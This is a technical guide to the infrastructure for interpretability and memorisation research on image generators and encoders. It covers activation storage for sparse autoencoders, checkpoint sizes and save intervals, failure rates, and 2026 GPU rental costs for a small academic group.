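Nearby parts of a picture usually have similar activations, so a random sample of tokens can represent a picture fairly well. But the group can no longer map everywhere a feature is active, and the sample may miss something small, such as a weapon in the background. If the group keeps 256 of 4,096 tokens, the sample has about a 77% chance of entirely missing an object that covers only four tokens.

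Because their resources were limited, Shabalin and colleagues generated pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels to reduce the number of tokens. This preserves the complete activation map and reduces the computation needed for generation, but features found at low resolution may not describe how the model produces fine detail in larger pictures.

Another option is to shorten each activation by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, called a projection. Xue and colleagues use a fixed projection to make saved activations the same length as the vector that represents a text, so that they can compare the two. A projection could also save space, since shortening each activation from 3,072 numbers to 768 would reduce the files to a quarter of their size.

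The group could not recover the original activations from the shortened ones. A direction found in the 768 shortened values doesn't determine a single direction in the original 3,072, so it would be harder to use for steering. Keeping only the directions that vary most would be risky for Flux in particular. Before Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations, their autoencoders explained more than 60% of the variation with fewer than 1,000 working features. Many more working features appeared after the rescaling, which suggests directions with little variation contain much of what researchers want to find.

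### Compression

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and link features across layers. Training them requires activations from every layer, not just one.

The software rounds each number to 8 bits and then applies ordinary lossless compression, like that in a zip file. Together, these shrink the data by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Draye and colleagues also report reducing the activations for a one-billion-parameter language model from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. That is a factor of five, so at least one of the figures must be very approximate.

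All their tests used language models, and the method may work less well on Flux. It uses one scaling factor per layer, so the largest number in a layer determines how finely the method can store all the others. Suppose the largest is 1,000 and a typical number is 1. With 127 levels on each side of zero, neighbouring levels are about 8 apart, so the typical number rounds to zero. The few highly variable directions that Shabalin and colleagues found in Flux could cause this problem. A separate scaling factor for each of the 3,072 positions would probably help, and would take almost no extra space.

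### Using the same activations repeatedly

An autoencoder can train on the same activations many times, so a group doesn't need to save a new activation for every training example. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fixed the total amount of training and varied how many different activations it used. The autoencoders' quality rose quickly as the saved set grew, then levelled off.

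The main experiments used one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Storing 1.28 billion activations from it would take 9.54 TiB. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features needed only 20 million activations, or 153 GiB, to come within half a percentage point of the best result for variation explained, using 64 passes through the data. One with about 128,000 features needed 160 million to meet the same standard, an eightfold saving. With half that tolerance and a smaller training budget, the saving for the largest autoencoder was only fourfold.

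Reuse can't teach an autoencoder about a feature that never appears in the saved set. Koriagin and colleagues give the chance of missing one. If a feature appears in a fraction *p* of activations, and *U* is the number of independent activations saved, then:

chance of missing the feature = (1 − p)^U

A feature that appears in one activation in ten million has about a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million activations. Many harmful subjects are rare, so an autoencoder may score well on average and still lack the feature a safety researcher wants. Researchers can reduce this risk by using prompts chosen to produce the subject.

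Independent samples are harder to get from images because the tokens in one picture resemble one another. If researchers keep every token, 20 million activations come from fewer than 5,000 Flux pictures. Keeping 400 tokens from each of 50,000 pictures takes the same storage space and covers many more subjects.

Koriagin and colleagues found similar patterns in other layers, in a second family of language models, and in mathematical text and Python code. They did not test images or measure running time, and their main results come from a single training run per setting. The saving may well carry over to image generators, but a group should confirm this by training on sets of two or three different sizes before deleting any data.

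### Recomputing activations instead of saving them

A group can avoid almost all storage by rerunning the generator each time it needs activations. Running one denoising step for 50,000 Flux images takes about 9 GPU-hours. If training an autoencoder requires 64 passes through the data, recomputing the activations takes about 580 GPU-hours, whereas saving one layer's activations at that step takes only 1.3 TB. Recomputing therefore makes sense for activations used once or twice, but not for long training runs.

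Draye and colleagues reached the same conclusion with language models. Reading saved activations was faster than recomputing them, and this made up for the time spent saving them once training had reused them enough times.

With a diffusion model, the group can save the noisy latents instead of all the activations, and recompute activations when needed. The activations at a step depend only on the model, the prompt, the step number and the noisy latent at that step, so the group can recompute any layer with one pass through the network, without repeating the earlier steps. Each latent takes about 0.5 MB, so saving all 50 for every picture in part (a) takes 1.3 TB. The recomputed activations may differ slightly because of rounding if the software or hardware changes.

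A reasonable plan for part (a) is to save activations from three layers, six steps and 256 random tokens per picture at 16 bits, and to save all the latents. The activations take about 1.4 TB and the latents 1.3 TB. This gives 77 million activations per layer, more than the 40 million Koriagin and colleagues needed for an autoencoder with about 32,000 features. Training an autoencoder of that size on 640 million examples takes about one and a half GPU-hours at full speed, and probably several in practice.

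Generating the images is the most demanding part of this plan, at around 455 GPU-hours for 50 steps. Using 20 steps, the minimum for Flux 1 Dev, would reduce this to about 180. Storage need not prevent the project if the group decides what to keep before starting.

### Shared tools and trained autoencoders

Groups can also avoid much of the work by using autoencoders that others have trained. Prisma, the toolkit by Joseph and colleagues, lets researchers read and change activations in more than 75 image and video models through one interface. It can save activations or recompute them during training.

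The toolkit comes with more than 80 trained autoencoders and similar networks, including sets for every layer of the base-sized versions of CLIP and DINO, another image encoder. Each turns 768 numbers into 49,152 features. Joseph and colleagues trained them on one pass through ImageNet. With 50 tokens per image, the activations for one CLIP layer would take about 100 GB, which almost any group could store. Sharing the trained networks mainly saves GPU time and the effort of finding settings that work.

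These settings don't carry over directly from language models. In one version of CLIP, more than 500 features were active for each patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in a small language model. Even when the number was limited to 64 or 128, some features responded to several unrelated things. Researchers who use the shared autoencoders still have to check whether a feature represents what it appears to represent.

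An autoencoder works only with the model and layer it was trained on, so none of the CLIP or DINO sets would work on the Flux image generator in part (a) or on the encoders that the group in part (c) trains from scratch. The sets suit researchers who are studying CLIP or DINO itself. Groups that need a larger model but lack the hardware to run it can sometimes read its activations remotely.

### Extraction from a trillion-parameter model

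In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight language model with about a trillion parameters. It saved one layer's activations for three billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. The job took six hours on ten nodes with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours.

Goodfire started with SGLang, a program that runs language models efficiently, and added code to save activations without making the GPUs wait:

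1. The GPU copies each activation to a reserved area of its own memory and carries on with the model.
2. A separate thread moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
3. Another thread compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Goodfire's code also had to match each activation to its text and position, which was difficult because SGLang joins unrelated texts into one batch and splits long ones. The team made the job easier by using existing text, so the model could process many tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. An image generator also processes all of a picture's tokens together at each step, but it has to complete the steps in order.

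Each node handled 14,000 tokens per second, which is consistent with the six hours. Goodfire says a simpler method would have taken closer to a week on the same machines. It also says tens of millions of tokens are enough for smaller models, which is consistent with the 30 million that Shabalin and colleagues used for Flux. The post shows examples of features and of steering the model with them, but it doesn't report how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations or what it cost to train.

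## Saving and resuming a training run

In part (b) of the example project, fine-tuning on 100,000 pictures would take about three days on a single A100, including the extra time for activation recomputation. If the machine stops on the third day, the group loses everything it has not saved. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, usually with its training state, from which a run can resume.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

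To continue exactly as if nothing had happened, a run needs more than the model's parameters.

| Saved item | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Parameters, as a 32-bit master copy | The run starts again from the beginning |
| Adam's two moments | The optimiser has to rebuild its averages, and the first updates can be erratic |
| Step number and learning-rate schedule | The size of the updates jumps back to its starting value |
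| State of the random number generators | Crops, noise levels and other random choices differ from those of an uninterrupted run |
| Data loader's position | The model sees some pictures again and misses others |

It is easy to forget to save the data loader's position. If the loader in part (c) went back to the first shard after every interruption, the model would see the pictures in the early shards more often than the rest and be more likely to memorise them. If only the unfiltered run had interruptions, the group might mistake the effect of the interruptions for an effect of the filter.

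Most open-weight releases contain only the parameters, so outsiders cannot continue the original run exactly. Activation checkpointing, also called activation recomputation, is different from saving a training checkpoint and produces no file.

A program can also load a checkpoint incorrectly without reporting an error. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small vision-language model for reading screenshots of security software. The code added low-rank layers and loaded the checkpoint in the wrong order, with a setting that ignores mismatches, so all 22 attention layers kept their random starting values. The error was visible in the overall size of the weights, which was 40.97, when random values would give 40.96. A related mistake affected runs that resumed partway through a training phase.

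A quick test would catch most such mistakes. The group records the model's error on one fixed batch before saving, then checks that the error is the same after loading.

### How large a checkpoint is

The master copy and the two moments each take four bytes per parameter. The program doesn't need to save the 16-bit copy, which it can recreate from the master copy, or the gradients, which it computes again at every step.

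checkpoint size = number of parameters × 12 bytes

12 billion × 12 bytes = 144 GB

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same rule to estimate 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Real files are slightly larger. In *From Detection to Recovery*, the infrastructure company Lablup (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter language model on 60 nodes. Each checkpoint took up 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

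| What the group saves | One copy | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model | 144 GB | 2.9 TB |
| 16-bit parameters only | 24 GB | 480 GB |
| Low-rank additions (1% of the parameters) with their training state | 1.4 GB | 29 GB |
| Full checkpoint of the small encoder in part (c) | 1.8 GB | 36 GB |

Twenty full checkpoints would cost about $54 a month in ordinary cloud storage, which a small group can afford, but the group rarely needs all twenty in full. Keeping the last two complete and only the 16-bit parameters of the other eighteen takes 720 GB. Two complete copies are needed because the machine may fail while writing the newest one. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a saving system that falls back to the previous copy when the latest is damaged.

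Large runs accumulate far more. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mainly because of checkpoints.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on writing files, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after an interruption. Let *δ* be the time one save takes, *T* the time between saves and *M* the average time between interruptions. Saving uses up a fraction *δ/T* of the run. An interruption can come at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average holds whatever the statistical pattern of the failures. The total is:

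fraction of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

Multiplying the two terms gives *δ/(2M)*, which does not depend on *T*. When two numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting *δ/T* equal to *T/(2M)* gives the best interval:

T = √(2δM)

Young proposed this rule in 1974 and Daly (2006) refined it, so engineers call it the Young-Daly rule. The approximation works when saves are short compared with the time between interruptions.

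If the group's disk can write 2 GB per second, saving 144 GB takes 72 seconds. With one interruption a day:

T = √(2 × 72 × 86,400) ≈ 3,530 seconds, or 59 minutes

| Time between saves | Saving, per day | Repeated work, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 173 minutes | 5 minutes | 178 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 58 minutes | 15 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 59 minutes | 29 minutes | 29 minutes | 59 minutes |
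| 2 hours | 14 minutes | 60 minutes | 74 minutes |
| 6 hours | 5 minutes | 180 minutes | 185 minutes |

Halving or doubling the best interval between saves loses only about 15 more minutes a day, so a rough guess at the interruption rate is good enough. Without any saves, an interrupted run has to start over, and if interruptions come at random once a day on average, a three-day run has only about a 5% chance of finishing without one.

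The small encoder in part (c) takes about a second to save, so the best interval between saves is under seven minutes, and the total loss is less than 0.5% of the running time.

Lablup compared the rule with a training run in which the team mostly saved every 134 minutes, although the rule recommended 45. Saving and repeating lost work took an estimated 2.2% of the time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. The average interruption lost 0.98 hours of work, close to the rule's assumption of half the interval between saves.

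Getting the machines running again took longer than that. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did, though the comparison is rough because only four automatic recoveries succeeded. One manual recovery took 53 hours. A three-person group has nobody on duty at night, so a script that restarts the job will probably save it more time than a better checkpoint interval. The script needs a limit on retries, since one automatic sequence failed 30 times in a row.

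### Hardware failures

A job that needs all its nodes stops when any one of them fails, so the average time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of nodes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports about 0.005 failures per node per day on two of Meta's research clusters, or one every 200 days for a single node. That rate gives fairly good predictions for other large runs:

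| Run | Nodes | Predicted time between failures | Observed time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's language model | 60 | 80 hours | 56 hours |
| Meta's Llama 3 | About 2,000 | 2.3 hours | 3.1 hours |

The Llama 3 figure comes from 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Both observed figures include software problems as well as hardware faults. Failure rates also change over time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a 16,000-GPU cluster where they varied sevenfold.

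At Meta's average failure rate, the three-day run in part (b) has a 1.5% chance of a hardware failure. Even at seven times that rate, a single node would run for about a month between failures. Hardware failure is therefore a minor problem for a group with one node, although it is a constant one for large developers.

Small groups still lose many jobs. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyzed 1.4 million jobs run over two and a half years on the GPU nodes of a shared cluster. About a quarter did not succeed, but GPU errors caused only 4,322 failures, or roughly 1% of the unsuccessful jobs. Jobs on nodes without GPUs failed just as often. Most losses presumably came from bugs, insufficient memory, cancelled jobs and time limits.

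### Spot instances and time limits

A spot instance is discounted cloud capacity that the provider can take back, often with between 30 seconds and two minutes of notice, so a 72-second save may not finish. How often providers take capacity back depends on demand from customers who pay full price, and no single published rate would apply to every region and type of GPU.

If the provider took the machine back every four hours on average, the best interval between saves would be 24 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take 10% of the time. Each restart would add to this because the replacement machine usually starts with an empty disk. In part (c), copying 3 TB of images back over a ten-gigabit connection would take 40 minutes, or four hours a day with six restarts. Keeping the images and checkpoints on a separate rented disk avoids the copying.

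University clusters have a similar problem when an urgent job can stop a less important one. Meta's research clusters guarantee even the lowest-priority jobs two hours of running time before they can be stopped. A group with that guarantee and no other information should save at least once within the two hours.

Shared clusters also commonly stop every job after a fixed time, such as 24 or 48 hours, to give other users a turn. With a 24-hour limit, the three-day run in part (b) would need at least four jobs. Because the limit is known in advance, the program can save just before it and lose almost no work. The group mainly loses time waiting in the queue for each new job to start.

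A large developer can reserve machines for months and pay staff to monitor them, but a group using a single node often depends on capacity that others leave free. Its training runs may therefore be interrupted more times in a week than hardware failures would interrupt them in years.

### Saving while training continues

With synchronous saving, the GPUs stop until the whole file is in storage. Asynchronous saving lets them continue:

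1. The GPUs copy the parameters and optimiser state into the computer's main memory.
2. Training resumes.
3. A separate program writes the copy to storage in the background.

The copying can overlap with the forward and backward passes because they don't change the parameters. It has to finish before the optimiser's next update, or the file would mix old and new values. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that makes the optimiser wait if the copying hasn't finished.

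NVIDIA measured the benefit of asynchronous saving on two sizes of Cosmos 3, with a save every 30 minutes. It shortened training by 4% on the smaller model, where a save took 72 seconds on average, and by 9% on the larger one, where a save took 167 seconds. The *δ/T* term predicts almost exactly these reductions. The slowest save took more than 12 minutes, and a synchronous run would have had to wait for all of it.

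In the Young-Daly rule, *δ* includes only the time the GPUs spend waiting. Copying 144 GB to main memory at 25 GB per second takes about six seconds, so the best interval falls from 59 minutes to 17, and the daily loss falls by the same proportion. However, the extra copy takes up memory. If the group fine-tunes on one GPU with offloading, main memory already holds 144 GB of training state and would need room for another 144 GB.

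According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), ordinary asynchronous systems can be slower than synchronous saving when each GPU holds many separate pieces of the model, because they save the pieces one after another. Very frequent saves also cause delays. The method in *LayerCheck* (2026) is designed for saving after every step, and it still added 12% to 20% to training time on three small language models.

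*GoCkpt* (2025) reports that training runs 7% to 38% faster with its method than with ordinary asynchronous saving, but those tests saved every 50 or 200 steps. With one save an hour, a six-second pause takes up less than 0.2% of the time, so the example project would gain almost nothing from these specialised systems.

In a sharded save, each of eight GPUs writes its own 18 GB, and no GPU has to collect the whole model first. This is faster only if the storage can accept the files in parallel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives five to ten seconds for a sharded save of the 70-billion-parameter model. Writing 840 GB in that time requires at least 84 GB per second. At the group's 2 GB per second, it would take seven minutes. Even expensive storage can be too slow. When many nodes saved at once on Lablup's cluster, write requests spent 93% of their time waiting in a queue.

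### Resuming on a different number of GPUs

A group that trained on eight GPUs may find only four free when it wants to continue. Older saving formats tie each file to one GPU, so the group has to merge the files and split them again for four GPUs before it can load them. Newer formats, such as PyTorch's distributed checkpoint format, record which part of the model each file contains, so the loading software can redistribute the parts automatically.

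The resumed run will still differ from an uninterrupted one. NVIDIA's software stores a separate random state for each GPU, and a GPU with no saved state keeps its current one. The data loader may also store a separate position for each GPU, in which case dividing the data differently can repeat or skip some images.

Batch size is a bigger problem. Four GPUs can usually replace eight by processing two smaller batches and adding up the gradients before each update. This works for part (b), but in part (c), two batches of 4,096 pairs provide only half as many picture-caption comparisons as one batch of 8,192. Special code can restore the missing comparisons but requires extra computing. Without that code, the group should wait for eight GPUs or use four for both versions from the start.

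### Finding out when a model learned something

Checkpoints also let researchers study earlier stages of training. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) tested one image generator at several points and found that the share of memorised outputs rose from 7.7% after 60,000 steps to 52.9% after 260,000. Someone with only the final model would know that it copies its training data, but not that stopping earlier would have prevented most of the copying.

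*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) compares two image models during training. At first they produce nearly identical images. Later their images diverge, and each model's images become more like its own training set. Developers could use this change to decide when to stop training.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) finds that the number of training steps before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. It argues that this explains why practical models, which are trained on huge datasets, rarely memorise. But a rule about a whole dataset can fail for individual pictures, such as the repeated ones that Stable Diffusion copied.

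Exact copies of training examples may also appear late in training. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models reproduce parts of training examples before they reproduce whole ones. A checkpoint that produces no exact copies may therefore still have memorised some of its training data.

The best checkpoint schedule for this research differs from the best one for recovery. In the study by Aladawi and colleagues, a removed concept came back after as few as 50 training images. One A100 would process that many in about two minutes, so hourly checkpoints would miss the change. The group should save by the number of images seen, and more often near the start. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), a study of how models connect words to what they refer to, took this approach, saving 33 checkpoints over 20,000 steps,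 with the shortest gaps at the beginning.

These copies usually need only the 16-bit parameters. In part (b), ten copies would take 240 GB. In part (c), a hundred copies for each version of the dataset would take 60 GB in total.

### Which models come with their checkpoints

Researchers who study image encoders have a good supply of intermediate checkpoints. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and a related design called MaMMUT in 15 sizes on public datasets, and released all the checkpoints. They kept the learning rate constant so that they could train each model size once and use its checkpoints in place of separate shorter runs, which cut computing by 98%. Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint from the middle usually performs worse than a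 model trained to finish at that point.

With *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) published major intermediate checkpoints of two models that answer questions about images, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They also released a separate model for each later stage, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both models began as text-only systems and learned to handle images and sound through further training. A safety researcher could use these releases to test whether the models' refusals changed during training.

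Image generators are harder to study this way. The developers of Flux 1, the model in parts (a) and (b), published finished models rather than a series of checkpoints from training. *i1* (2026) describes a text-to-image model released with its code, data recipe and comparison experiments, but does not list a series of checkpoints among the releases. Photoroom promised "intermediate releases" while it trained its generator PRX, but these may be a few early versions rather than a regular series.

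Text models are well ahead of image generators in published checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI has published 267 for one small language model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Anyone who wants a comparable set for an image generator will probably have to train the generator themselves, and most groups would have to use a model much smaller than Flux.

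## Getting several GPUs at once

At full speed on A100s, the example project needs about 930 GPU-hours: 455 to generate the images in part (a), 75 for the fine-tuning in part (b), and 400 to train the two encoders in part (c) for ten passes each. One node with eight A100s could do this in five days. The total would still be small with failed attempts and follow-up tests included. The group may find it harder to get eight GPUs in one place at the same time.

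### Budget, quota, capacity and interconnect

Researchers who say they have "access" to GPUs can mean any of four things:

- Budget: money they are allowed to spend on GPUs.
- Quota: a provider's permission to rent up to a certain number.
- Capacity: machines that are free on the day.
- Interconnect: links fast enough for the GPUs to work together on one job.

A project can fail for lack of any one of these four. For example, a group with money may have no quota. *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains that AWS sets default limits for each region and rejects any request that would exceed them. Customers have to apply for an increase separately in each region, and AWS reviews every application.

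Google Cloud warns customers that a quota doesn't reserve a machine. In *Unable to create VM Instance with GPU*, a customer called zens had a quota for A100s in a western US region, but the chosen zone had none free.

Even eight free GPUs may be too poorly connected for the job. Suppose the group wants to shard the 12-billion-parameter model in part (b) and gets two nodes with four A100s each, on an ordinary ten-gigabit network. Each node stores half of the 24 GB of parameters. At every step it has to fetch the other 12 GB for the forward pass, fetch them again for the backward pass, and receive 12 GB of gradients:

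36 GB × 8 ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 29 seconds

The arithmetic for one picture per GPU takes about 2.7 seconds, so the GPUs would be idle about 90% of the time. The network between AWS's eight-GPU H100 nodes runs at 3,200 gigabits per second, according to DoiT's price and specification listing, *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*. At that speed the transfer takes about a tenth of a second.

Part (c) could run over the slow network with much less delay. Its model has only 150 million parameters, so sending the gradients takes about 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds of computing for a batch of 8,192 images.

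The whole project also fits in a single eight-GPU node, where fast links connect the GPUs. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, which is enough for the parameters, gradients and optimiser data of a 40-billion-parameter model but leaves no room for activations. Full fine-tuning near or above that size needs fast links between nodes, unless the group offloads data to main memory.

### What academic researchers have

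The best evidence on university hardware comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days.

Cloud computing did little to help, because 85% of respondents had no budget for it. They relied on their institutions' own machines, and 41% said those machines didn't support jobs that span several nodes. One respondent said the lack of a connection between nodes was a problem for models with more than seven billion parameters. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower.

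Access to GPUs varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer GPUs (RTX 3090s). A Swiss respondent expected a national programme to provide thousands of H100s for the country's universities.

These percentages are rough. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. Researchers frustrated with their hardware may have been more likely to reply. Even in a random sample of 50, the 41% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The survey also covered AI researchers in general, not safety researchers, and it predates the price rises of 2026.

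The example project would take almost ten days on four A100s at full speed. That is too long for the typical respondent but possible for the better-equipped ones.

### How long training takes on university GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train well-known models from scratch on this kind of hardware. They timed a few training steps and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original recipe. The work covered nearly 3,000 configurations and used about 2,000 GPU-hours.

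Two of the models, ViT and ConvNeXt, were image classifiers. ViT is a vision transformer with 325 million parameters, and ConvNeXt is an older type of network with 390 million. Both training recipes process about 1.3 billion images, counting repeats. The table gives the estimated training time in days.

| GPUs | ViT, default settings | ViT, tuned | ConvNeXt, default settings | ConvNeXt, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
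| One RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 255 | 156 | 240 | 154 |
| Four RTX 3090s | 63 | 45 | 60 | 49 |
| Four A6000s (48 GB) | 72 | 31 | 68 | 33 |
| One A100 (80 GB) | 246 | 53 | 236 | 59 |
| Four A100s | 62 | 14 | 60 | 16 |
| Eight A100s | 32 | 7 | 31 | 8 |
| Eight H100s (80 GB) | 12 | 4 | 13 | 5 |

Tuning meant switching on several standard speed-ups and then testing up to 22 combinations of activation recomputation, sharding and offloading. This made training 4.3 times as fast on average for the language models in the study. The best combination of these memory-saving methods was 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so a group that guesses its settings can easily waste half its GPU time. The search takes only a few hours for each model and type of GPU.

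The vision models gained about as much on A100s but far less on RTX 3090s. With default settings, four A100s were hardly faster than four RTX 3090s, although an A100 costs about 15 times as much. This is probably because both vision models use 32-bit arithmetic, and A100s handle it quickly only in a special mode that drops some of the least significant digits. A group that didn't know about this mode could spend four times as long on the same experiment.

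Real runs would often take longer than these estimates. Khandelwal and colleagues used randomly generated pixels as input, so their measurements exclude data loading. They assumed that researchers would prepare the data in advance, and gave each GPU four processor cores. At the 82 images per second per core estimated earlier for ImageNet photographs, the 32 cores for eight GPUs would supply about 2,600 images per second. To train ViT in four days, eight H100s need about 3,700. Without more cores or smaller files, data loading would add more than a day and a half.

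The benchmark is still good evidence that university hardware can train medium-sized image encoders, but it didn't include diffusion models. Its largest model, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, needed about a month on eight H100s.

### Rental prices and shortages in 2026

Renting has become harder since that survey. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026 the price had risen 60% in a year, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. That figure also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

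SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its price data and helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it benefits when customers worry about a shortage. Other companies' data also show prices rising, but by different amounts. Silicon Data's prices, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. Two October articles cite Ornn Data for the rise in H100 prices since January, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%.

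Prices alone understate how hard it is to get GPUs. SemiAnalysis' table of monthly prices, published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, the last month listed. Yet its combined index of H100 prices barely changed, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. SemiAnalysis explains that providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so a shortage shows up first as a lack of available machines.

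When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, and some large providers no longer rented out single nodes. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that one customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental in September 2026 and still found nothing. The highest going rate in the delta was 87,000 yuan a month.

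Not every kind of GPU rental is sold out. On 10 October 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found single H100s from about $1.68 an hour on Vast.ai, where independent owners rent out their machines (*H100 Rental Prices Compared*, 2025, updated October 2026). These could suit part (a), in which each GPU works separately. However, the cheapest offer came from an unverified host, and a group that studies harmful images should think carefully before storing them on such a machine.

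Contracts have also become longer. The Wall Street Journal article says cloud providers now often require multiyear commitments, with as much as 30% of the cost paid upfront, and sometimes ask start-ups for a guarantor. Those terms are designed for companies that need GPUs all year, but a university group whose project lasts a few weeks can rarely accept them.

### What eight GPUs cost for a month

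The table shows the price of running one node with eight H100s for 730 hours. Most prices come from IntuitionLabs' check of providers' price lists on 10 October 2026. The spot price is the lowest that DoiT listed in May, and the one-year commitment price is an April figure from Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*.

| Offer | Price per hour | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, spot | $16.04 | $11,700 |
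| Lambda, on demand | $31.92 | $23,300 |
| AWS, one-year commitment | $34.68 | $25,300 |
| Nebius, on demand | $36.00 | $26,300 |
| AWS, short reservation | $47.76 | $34,900 |
| CoreWeave, on demand | $49.24 | $35,900 |
| AWS, on demand | $55.04 | $40,200 |
| Google Cloud, on demand | $88.49 | $64,600 |
| Azure, on demand | $98.32 | $71,800 |

The most expensive offer costs six times as much as the cheapest for a similar machine. Price lists don't show whether a provider has a machine to rent, so the cheapest offer may be unavailable.

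Prices can also change quickly. In June 2025, AWS cut on-demand prices for its H100 nodes by up to 45% (AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025). In early 2026, it raised the price of reserved H200 nodes by about 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions (ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*). By August, the price was $47.76 (AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*).

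In August, the same AWS page listed a reserved H100 node at $41.53 an hour in the US and $37.76 in London, Sydney and several other regions. By October the price was $47.76 everywhere. Negotiated discounts give little protection against such increases. They are usually percentages, so a 15% rise in the public price raises the discounted price by 15% too (InfoQ, 2026).

### Owning, renting and reserving

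Khandelwal and colleagues estimated in September 2024 that a machine with eight A100s cost about $160,000 to buy, and one with eight H100s about $250,000. At AWS's October price for short reservations, $250,000 pays for about 5,200 hours, or seven months of continuous use. Owning is therefore cheaper for a department that keeps its GPUs busy for years, even after paying for electricity, cooling and maintenance. The purchase prices may be out of date, because SemiAnalysis reports that manufacturers raised server prices sharply in early 2026.

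One three-person project can't justify that purchase. H100s trained the two vision models about twice as fast as A100s, so the project would need about 465 H100-hours. Tripling that to allow for failed runs and extra tests gives about 175 hours on an eight-GPU node, which fits within eight days.

| Way of getting eight H100s | Cost for the project | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | About $250,000 | Only worthwhile if many projects share the machine |
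| AWS, on demand | $10,600 | There may be no free machine |
| AWS, short reservation | $9,200 | The group pays in advance and can't cancel |
| AWS, spot | $3,100, plus repeated work | AWS can take the machine back at any time |
| AWS, one-year commitment | $304,000 | The group pays for 357 days it doesn't need |

On-demand rental is the most convenient option when machines are available. An AWS user quoted by InfoQ said that customers can rarely start these large GPU machines on demand and in practice have to reserve them.

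Such reservations, which AWS calls Capacity Blocks, suit parts (b) and (c) best. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* says customers can book up to eight weeks ahead. AWS places the machines close together on a fast network, and they don't count towards the on-demand quota. A reservation therefore solves three of the four problems if a suitable date is available and the group can afford it.

With a reservation, the group also pays for idle GPUs if the images are still downloading or the code has a bug when the reservation begins. The group should first test the whole program on a single cheap GPU with a small sample of the data. AWS starts shutting machines down at 11:00 UTC on the last day, half an hour before the reservation ends, so the program has to save its final checkpoint before the shutdown starts.

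Spot instances cost less than a third of the on-demand price. DoiT lists an interruption rate below 5% for this machine, but the rate covers only machines that have already started, so it doesn't show how often requests for one fail. Google's discount is smaller. A node that costs $88.49 on demand costs $50.32 as a spot instance.

The group can save money by running part (a) on single GPUs, including spot instances, which works because each picture is independent and an interruption loses little work. Parts (b) and (c) then need the eight-GPU node for about four days, with the same allowance for failures. A four-day reservation costs about $4,600.

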